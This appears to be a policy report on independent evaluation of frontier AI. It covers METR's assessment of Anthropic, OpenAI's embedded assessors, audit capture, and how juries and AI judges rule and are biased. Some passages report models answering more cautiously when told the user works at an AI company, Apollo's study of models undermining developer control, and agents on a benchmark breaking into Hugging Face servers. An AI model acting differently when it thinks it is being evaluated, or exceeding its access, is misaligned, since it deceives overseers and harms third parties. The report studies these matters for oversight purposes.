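METR has criticized Anthropic and kept its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report that covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and framing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access".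 Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. One case cannot show that the prospect of future access never influences an evaluator, but it is evidence that criticism does not always end the relationship.

By then METR was already working on a larger assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. On such a small team,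 one member's job talks with Anthropic could matter a good deal.

METR published its findings on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The team was not unanimous. A composite of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

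Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to say where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting sensitive information.

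METR's access was valuable because it let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote internally. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with this number, but it would lead most readers to expect a much lower one.

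In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have made this criticism as confidently. The assessment did not include hands-on tests of unreleased models, which METR neither requested nor received, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's records than about how those models behave.

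### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but also concluded that their access fell far short of what Altman had promised.

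The published terms support the critics on this point. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, read the models' raw reasoning, and review selected safety tests. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in advance and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

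Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The public would therefore learn of a serious problem in such a model only if OpenAI disclosed it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

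The two organisations also intend to carry out a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not yet agreed the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better access in the second assessment, which is the kind of leverage Bak-Coleman describes.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of some of the most candid evidence an embedded evaluator can collect, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm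 something.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this supplements the developer's work, and readers should not treat it as an independent check.

| Question | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
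| Who pays? | Nobody, apart from free tokens | Nobody, apart from computing costs | Anthropic |
| Who chooses? | Anthropic invites METR | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Anthropic |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic can decline requests | OpenAI decides on requests | No agreed standard when announced |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and no results on internal-only models | No agreed standard when announced |
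| What do the evaluators stand to gain? | One discussed a job with Anthropic | Hope of a broader second assessment | Accenture has other business with Anthropic |

METR and Transluce do best on payment, but in all three cases the developer chose its evaluator. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company's public statement was misleading.

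### Whether anyone has to act on a finding

An independent evaluator can be right and still have no effect. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 adverse ones about identifiable models or developers, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

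The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response by the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, that the company documented and explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a significant finding, because a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The study's data do not show how many problems were quietly fixed, and customers cannot tell either. The data do show that outsiders can rarely confirm that an evaluation led to a repair.

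The published terms help explain the lack of binding action. None of the September letter's five conditions requires a company to respond to what evaluators find. Transluce's summary of its agreement lists ways to escalate disputes about access and redactions, but no action OpenAI must take after an adverse finding. Anthropic states that its models' safety remains its own responsibility. A board or regulator may choose to act on an outside finding, but these arrangements don't require anyone to do so.

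Letting evaluators block a release would be a drastic change, because they would need the legal authority and accountability of a regulator. A more modest rule would require companies to publish a response to every serious finding, even if only to explain why they won't act on it. Readers could then tell whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or had ignored it.

### Who checks the certifier

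In older industries, accreditation bodies check laboratories and certifiers. They examine whether each one has competent staff, sound methods and protection against conflicts of interest, and they can withdraw their approval. Because they do not repeat every test, an accredited laboratory can still publish a wrong result. Accreditors can also be too lenient, so a body with public authority has to oversee them.

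The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that the US Congress create a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opt in would pay fees to fund it. The assignment rule resembles the Gujarat reform, because auditors would no longer need to please a client to get their next job. The opt-in is a weakness, since the companies most worried about an audit have the most reason to stay out. Governments could counter this by buying only from companies that take part.

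*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. It suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates this contribution at $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would thus provide $50 million to $250 million. For comparison, Anthropic's expected investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

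Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, and they would rotate evaluators between companies after a set period. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would not depend on keeping one company satisfied. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole for money, so it protects better against evaluators favouring one developer than against evaluators going easy on all of them.

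The EU is developing its own checks on external evaluators. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Code of Practice gives external evaluators a role in this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, proposes scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's AI Office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, and the Office's views may still change. The proposal treats external evaluations as evidence for a risk assessment, and the legal duty to act stays with the provider.

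The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. At the middle level, it sees some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about the model. At the highest, it can examine and retrain the model and gets comprehensive information. Evaluators may also have little time to investigate a surprising result. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

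Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement gives auditors steady work and prevents developers from declining to be examined. But Gujarat's plants were also legally required to be audited, and their auditors still reported few violations as long as the plants could choose and pay them.

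### When an audit protects the company

A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In Gujarat, most of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit had an official document that recorded them as within it, which was more useful to them than having no audit.

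Critics of embedded evaluation have a related worry, stated in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He said auditors mainly need to talk to people. But the closer they get to those people, the harder it becomes to criticise them. Chiodo described auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks and make friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

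*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

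METR's November findings weaken the claim that such an evaluator will only report favorably on its host. The point about authority still stands, because METR could not make Anthropic correct its report, only say publicly that the report was misleading.

Working inside a company may change the evidence an evaluator sees. Researchers at Transluce told models that different kinds of people were using them and kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked at an AI company. An embedded evaluator whom the model identifies as an employee could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Testing from outside the company with ordinary accounts would help detect the difference.

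## When a result needs a jury and how the jury should rule

Even an independent certifier may have no obvious way to score a proof, a medical note or a safety argument. If no program can score the work, the certifier needs judges, and how they reach a verdict can change the result.

### What makes a group of judges a jury

A jury is two or more judges who rule on the same outputs under the same criteria, with a stated method for combining their rulings. Four other ways of reaching a verdict resemble a jury.

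| Method | How the verdict arises | Difference from a jury |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Somebody fixes the right answer before the test | Nobody has to interpret the output |
| Single examiner | One person or AI model rules | No second ruling can expose a mistake |
| Crowd vote | Many people vote, usually on different outputs | The voters have no fixed membership and often no common criteria |
| Consensus committee | Members discuss the output until they agree | The verdict replaces the members' separate opinions |

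A crowd vote is a good way to find out what people like, but it is less suitable for questions that need expertise. According to Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, for example, the typical rater cannot tell whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations presents each side's best arguments fairly. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that open voting sites may not verify voters, which leaves the sites vulnerable to spam and bots.

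A program should replace the jury wherever it can check the whole claim, because it costs little to run and gives the same ruling every time. A program should also handle any part of a judgement that it can check fully. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI's method leaves tasks such as adding up scores and applying deductions to ordinary code and uses AI models only for steps that require judgement. However, it is a mistake to adopt a convenient check that doesn't test the claim itself, such as confirming only that a medical note has a section on follow-up care.

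If no program can check a result, a single judge may be enough when mistakes would do little harm, such as when a developer compares two drafts of a prompt. A jury is worth the extra cost when one judge's error could change an important decision, or when competent people may reasonably disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish error from reasonable disagreement. If judges disagree about whether a note kept an emergency instruction, at least one of them is wrong, and someone should settle the matter. If they disagree about whether a note is complete enough, they may both have good reasons, so the report should preserve the disagreement.

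### Who marked the Olympiad answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20. It has six problems worth 7 points each, and contestants must write full proofs. Chen (2026) points out in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that markers have to look for logical errors and missing conditions as well as a correct final answer.

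For human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), team leaders agree the marks with coordinators, who are mathematicians applying a common scheme to every country's answers. A clean, standard proof is quick to mark. For an unusual or incomplete one, the coordinators must decide how serious each gap is and mark similar gaps in other answers the same way. The IMO's "Jury", which this report would call a committee, is the assembly of team leaders. It can settle disputes and, under the IMO regulations, amend the general rules.

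AI developers have used several kinds of marker. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems using formal languages, in which a program can check proofs. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the work by the same criteria used for the contestants and gave it 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Their models wrote proofs in ordinary prose, so the scores depended on the markers' judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results. OpenAI had tested its model itself without entering the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI said that three former medallists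 had marked each proof independently, as Zira Daily reported.

OpenAI's result was self-reported even though a jury of medallists marked it, because OpenAI ran the model, recruited the markers and decided what to publish. The jury still makes the score more credible than marking by OpenAI's own staff would. OpenAI also published the proofs, which helps more than the medallists' credentials because any mathematician can mark the proofs again. But outsiders cannot repeat the run or find out how many other proofs the model wrote. A contributor to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, an online forum discussion, also wanted to see the exact prompts, because even a small hint can make a problem much easier.

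Outside markers graded Google DeepMind's proofs, but calling the result "certified" overstates what readers could verify. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) argues that such claims are misrepresentations because consulting a few coordinators is not official marking. According to the forum discussion, no formal agreement or rules governed AI participation that year. Google did quote the IMO's president confirming the 35 points. But the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. The marks were therefore good outside evidence about the proofs, but readers had only Google DeepMind's word for how its model had produced them.

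By July 2026, the process was apparently more formal. Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each reported a perfect 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked the answers. If so, its proofs were marked independently, but the ban on human help still depended on how well the organisers could enforce it on a company's own computers.

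The same article shows how little a claimed score of 42 can mean without these details. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported personally running a test in which four more AI systems scored 42. One came from Anthropic, in which Menlo has invested. The article does not mention who marked the proofs. The systems may well deserve full marks, but a reader cannot treat all six scores as the same kind of evidence.

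### Choosing judges and keeping them apart

Judges need to know the subject and have no stake in the result. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, Forum AI gives candidate judges practice cases, some already scored and some ambiguous, and examines how carefully they reason. The senior experts who set the standards are mostly different people from those who later apply them. Forum AI uses named experts because a public reputation gives them something to lose. This is a sensible safeguard, but Forum AI sells such evaluations, and well-known experts may hope for work from the developers they judge.

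Appointments can create conflicts of interest even in an established contest. Under IOAI's *AI Model Track*, the rules for AI models at the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, each organisation that enters may nominate a representative to the track's jury, subject to approval by the Olympiad's jury and board. These representatives probably understand the models well. The organisers could keep that expertise and reduce the conflict by barring jurors from ruling on entries from their own organisation or a direct rival. Organisers should also disclose funding. IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* identifies OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. Readers should know about this sponsorship if the IMO's coordinators mark OpenAI's answers, though it does not show that anyone's marks are affected.

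Judges are less likely to favour a system if they do not know which one wrote the answer. They should also not see earlier verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Removing a company's name may not hide its identity, because models have recognisable styles. A certifier can check by asking judges to guess which system wrote each answer. If there are four systems and judges guess correctly 60% of the time, rather than the roughly 25% expected by chance, removing the names has not hidden the systems' identities.

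Judges should rule privately before they discuss a result. Discussion can help when one judge has noticed an error that the others missed, but it can also lead everyone to agree with a confident colleague who is wrong. If judges change their minds after a discussion, the certifier should keep both sets of rulings so that readers can see how much the judges agreed beforehand.

Wargames, in which a referee decides what each side's moves achieve, have a long tradition of rules for making such decisions. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies this tradition to AI evaluation. In one method described by the wargame designer Tom Mouat, participants separately estimate a move's chance of success, then reveal their numbers at the same time. Some of Mouat's voting methods also let participants answer "not sure", and the number who do is itself a finding.

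A jury that allows abstentions has to decide in advance how to count them. If judges pass 70 outputs, fail 20 and abstain on 10, the pass rate is 70% if abstentions count as failures, 78% if the certifier leaves them out and 80% if they count as passes. Publishing the numbers of passes, failures and abstentions lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer.

Judges should also write down their reasons, because they may agree on a verdict for different reasons. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians and an AI judge sometimes agreed that an answer for patients was incomplete, but rarely named the same omission. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have overestimated how much they agreed. Written reasons also make appeals possible. Wohnig and colleagues note that appeals are normal in important exams but missing from AI testing.

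### Majority, mean and median

The rule for combining marks can decide the winner. In this invented example, three judges mark answers from systems A, B and C out of 7:

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | First choices | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 0 | **2** | 3.3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **4.3** | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | **5** |

A wins by majority because two of the three judges prefer it. B has the highest mean, and C has the highest median, or middle mark.

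A majority vote counts each judge's preference but ignores its strength. The mean also takes strength into account, so one extreme judge can have a large effect. Without Judge 3, B would have the lowest mean instead of the highest. If Judge 3 worked for B's developer, this would be a serious problem. The median limits the influence of one extreme mark, which is why Mouat recommends it for groups of fewer than about twenty.

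But Judge 3, the outlier, may have given A a zero after finding a fatal error that the others missed. A majority vote or a median would mostly discount that finding. In judging a proof, one valid objection outweighs any number of favourable votes, so the jury should first examine the reason for the zero and then let all the judges mark again.

For a simple pass or fail, majority and median give the same verdict when the number of judges is odd. An even number can split equally and needs a rule for ties. In the process Goldfarb and colleagues use, a senior expert settles most disagreements about individual items, and deeper ones go to a larger group, which votes only if it cannot agree. This produces a usable label, but its users should be able to see that the experts were divided. More elaborate statistical methods can weight judges by reliability, but they need data on how the judges' errors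 are related.

### Human experts and AI judges

People cannot read everything that AI systems now write. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. If a clinician needed three minutes to check each note, checking them all once would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 full-time clinicians, and having a jury of three check each note would take 3,750 clinicians.

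AI judges are far cheaper than human ones. In Epstein's experiment, one model produced about 3,000 tokens per ruling. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, each ruling costs 6 cents, excluding input tokens. Three minutes of a clinician's time at $100 an hour costs $5, about 80 times as much.

Human and AI judges are more evenly matched in knowledge. AI models now score full marks at the Olympiad, so a leading model may follow a difficult proof better than many human markers could. But AI judges can be surprisingly bad at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs compared complete medical notes with copies missing one fact. The judges told them apart little better than chance, although they were good at noticing added or altered facts. A clinician who knows what a note should contain may notice the missing fact, if there is time to check the note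 against the record of the visit.

Experts are also an imperfect standard. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three academic urologists reviewed warnings that an AI auditor raised about 124 consultations. They had the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement on which warnings mattered was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion counted as correct.

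Forum AI tries to combine the two. It interviews experts for hundreds of hours, then writes standards that an AI judge can apply to large numbers of answers. Goldfarb and colleagues tested this method on the neutrality of AI answers about the news. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The result is promising, but it comes from a company with a stake in it and covers only one application. Forum AI also says that its experts reason better than current AI about complex political issues, but its article on choosing experts includes no measurements to support this.

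Juries made up entirely of AI models go back at least to 2024, when Verga and colleagues replaced one large AI judge with a panel of three smaller models from different developers (*Replacing Judges with Juries*). The panel showed less bias and agreed more closely with people, at less than a seventh of the cost. Those models are long out of date, and later results are less clear. In a more recent evaluation of an AI system for children's medicine, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. A panel can still be useful if nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

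### An experiment with fixed dice

While Verga and colleagues varied who judged, Epstein varied how much freedom the judges had. Epstein used the records of an AI-refereed game about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players, who included the lab, the investigators and a regulator, all followed fixed scripts. Nine games with 42 actions each gave 378 actions to judge.

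For each action, the player claims a chance of success. The referee sets a difficulty and may add a bonus to the roll of a 20-sided die. The action succeeds if the total is at least as high as the difficulty. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the way the referee ruled:

- **Fixed rule:** The player's claimed chance sets the difficulty, and the numbers of arguments for and against the action set the bonus.
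- **Adjustable rule:** An AI judge starts from the fixed rule and can depart from it within limits, giving its reasons.
- **Free judgement:** An AI judge sets the difficulty itself and treats the player's claim as one more piece of evidence.
- **Panel:** Four AI judges from different developers rule freely without seeing one another's views, and the median decides.

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The fixed rule set a difficulty of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set a difficulty of 12 with no bonus, so the same action failed.

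Epstein then had two judges rule on the same actions again. The share of outcomes that changed is the judge's noise floor:

| Judge | Adjustable rule | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge that starts from a rule should be steadier, so the size of the effect is more informative than its direction. With free judgement, each judge disagreed with itself on roughly one action in seven. The judges did not become steadier under the adjustable rule simply by copying it. Opus was steadier than Gemini, even though Opus kept the rule's difficulty in only 16.4% of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 92.9%.

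Comparisons between judges must also account for the noise floor. When Epstein replaced Opus with Gemini under free judgement, 17.5% of outcomes changed. But two judges with the same underlying tendencies and this much noise would have disagreed on about 14.7% of outcomes, so the difference between the models accounts for only about 3 points. Running each judge once and attributing the whole 17.5% to the choice of model would overstate its effect about sixfold. The excess was also about 3 points under the adjustable rule, but nine games are too few to confirm either figure.

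The panel changed 40 of the fixed rule's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. A certifier that compared only the pass rates, 72% and 74%, might conclude that the two methods were interchangeable, although they disagreed on more than one action in ten. Epstein did not rerun the panel, so nobody knows how many of the 40 changes were noise. When Epstein reran single judges with free judgement, a little over half of their departures from the fixed rule were noise.

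Neither disagreement nor abstention worked as a warning sign on this panel. Epstein expected the panel to depart from the rule more often when its members' estimates were far apart. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes when the estimates were close together and 10.5% when they were far apart, and overall there was almost no correlation between the spread of estimates and changed outcomes. The judges could also abstain if they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Abstaining required a confidence below 0.4, and their stated confidence averaged 0.76 and never fell below 0.56. Offering AI judges a way to abstain may therefore achieve little unless the instructions make them consider it seriously.

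The panel also shows why a jury must combine the right quantity, which here is the chance of success. On one action, its members set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6, so the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. The members who set difficulties of 11 and 17 therefore agreed on the chance. The median chance is 65%, but taking the medians of the difficulties and bonuses separately would give 13 and 4.5, a combination that no judge had chosen, and a chance of 60%. A jury for an AI evaluation could make the same mistake by taking separate medians of a score and a penalty.

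Some of the game's published conclusions depended on very few rulings. One rested on 15 and changed with four of the six alternative methods, and whenever Epstein ran the same judge again. Another rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run, though in only eight in one repeat run. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about which judge is best. Four conclusions from one game cannot establish a general rule, but counting the rulings takes almost no effort.

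### What the experiment cannot settle

The experiment measures how much rulings change, not which ones are right. No human experts have judged the same actions, but Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of them without seeing the AI rulings.

A steady procedure can still be bad. The fixed rule has a noise floor of zero, but it bases the difficulty on the player's own claim. A player who claimed 90% instead of 60% would face a difficulty of 3 instead of 9. A developer that knew this could train its model to sound confident.

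The evidence also comes from one game with scripted players, and the judges saw less of the game than a human referee would. Epstein has not tested whether the results carry over to marking AI outputs against a rubric. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the first, and the companies may have updated their models in between. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that ran the game and could benefit if AI evaluators adopt wargaming methods.

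### Telling readers how the jury ruled

Epstein proposes that every evaluation with judges publish an adjudication statement, a short account of how they ruled. The experiment's own statement has some gaps:

| Item | What Epstein reports about the experiment |
|---|---|
| Method, including whether judges can abstain | Four methods; only panel members could abstain |
| Exact judge, settings and harness | Names of the models, but not their exact versions or all settings |
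| Rubric and order of the items | One prompt per method, available on request; actions in game order |
| Agreement between judges | Swapping judges changed about 8% or 17.5% of outcomes, depending on the method |
| The judge's share of the score or its variation | A breakdown of the variation |
| Human audit | None yet |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | Between 11 and 190 |
| Noise floor | 3–6% with the adjustable rule, 14–16% with free judgement |

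Most of this information should already be in an evaluator's records. Measuring the noise floor requires the judge to rule on everything twice. This is cheap with AI judges, but a human jury could repeat only a random sample to save money. The judge's exact instructions deserve particular attention. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written medical notes in which changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

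The judge's share of the score limits how much damage a poor judge can do. Epstein recommends letting a program score everything it can, such as whether an agent made the required tool calls, and leaving the rest to judges. If judges control 15% of a weighted-average score, replacing them can change it by at most 15 points out of 100. The gap between two systems can change by up to 30 points, because one system may lose 15 while the other gains 15.

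Close rivals can swap ranks with much smaller shifts. For example, if system A scores 80 on the mechanical part and 60 from the judges, its total is 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 77.0. If system B scores 78 and 70, its total is 76.8. If new judges then give A 55 and B 75, the totals become 76.3 and 77.6, and B leads. A shift this small could also move a system across a pass mark.

Reducing the judges' share makes a score steadier, but an evaluator can reduce it too far. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubrics tend to narrow towards what people can label reliably. An evaluator could cut the judges' share of a medical test from 50% to 15% by adding checks of spelling, formatting and dose arithmetic. The score would vary less between juries, but it would depend less on whether the note contained what the patient needed.

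## Judge bias and how to measure it

Judge bias is error that goes in the same direction every time, whereas noise can go in either direction and changes when the judge rules again. Running the same judge twice, as Epstein did, reveals its noise but not its bias, because a judge that gives every long answer two extra points will do so both times.

Adding judges reduces random error, but it reduces bias only if the judges don't share it. Suppose each judge's marks contain random error with an SD of 6 points. The random error in the mean of five independent judges' marks has an SD of 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 points. If all five also add 6 points to long answers, the mean mark for those answers is 6 points too high, compared with 1.2 points if only one judge does so.

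Raters can reasonably disagree over the criteria, and this disagreement is distinct from noise and bias. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers tasks where more than one rating can be correct. Evaluators usually merge the human ratings into a single "gold" label and pick the AI judge that matches it best. In the study, the judge picked this way performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. A certifier can let human raters mark every rating they would accept, and count the AI judge as wrong only when its rating falls outside that set.

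| Bias | Test | Do more judges remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position: favouring an answer because of where it appears | Swap the order | Not if they all see the same order |
| Length: favouring longer answers | Pad an answer with empty text | Only if the new judges lack the bias |
| Severity: marking everything too low or too high | Have judges mark the same items | Only if strict and lenient judges balance out |
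| Self-preference: favouring one's own outputs or model family | Have every judge mark every system | They dilute it if they are unrelated |
| Reputation and affiliation: favouring famous or familiar authors | Hide or change the author's name | Not if they all see the name |

### Position and length

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight AI judges on pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model.

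Random noise can also make a judge's verdict differ between the two orders. A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently in each order, would contradict itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs even without position bias. Yang and colleagues used settings that keep random variation low, so noise probably explains only a small part of their figures. A certifier can check whether noise is the cause by counting how often the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders and how often it picks the answer shown second in both. Noise alone would make the two counts roughly equal.

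*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a clear bias toward the first answer in four families of open-weight models from 2024. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%. Random noise cannot produce a rate above 50%, which is the rate for a judge that guesses. The judges also chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, which implies that in nearly all the reversed pairs they picked whichever answer came first.

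Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either system on average, but it turns the bias into noise. Showing the judge both orders and counting a reversal as a tie avoids this, but takes twice as many judgements. It also discards a lot of information if the judge is poor; Gemma 2 gave a usable verdict on only about 21% of pairs.

Length bias is harder to demonstrate because a longer answer may be better, so the evaluator has to lengthen answers with text that adds no information. When Yang and colleagues did this, their measure of length bias was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four AI judges, so a certifier that adds a judge at random may well add another with the same bias.

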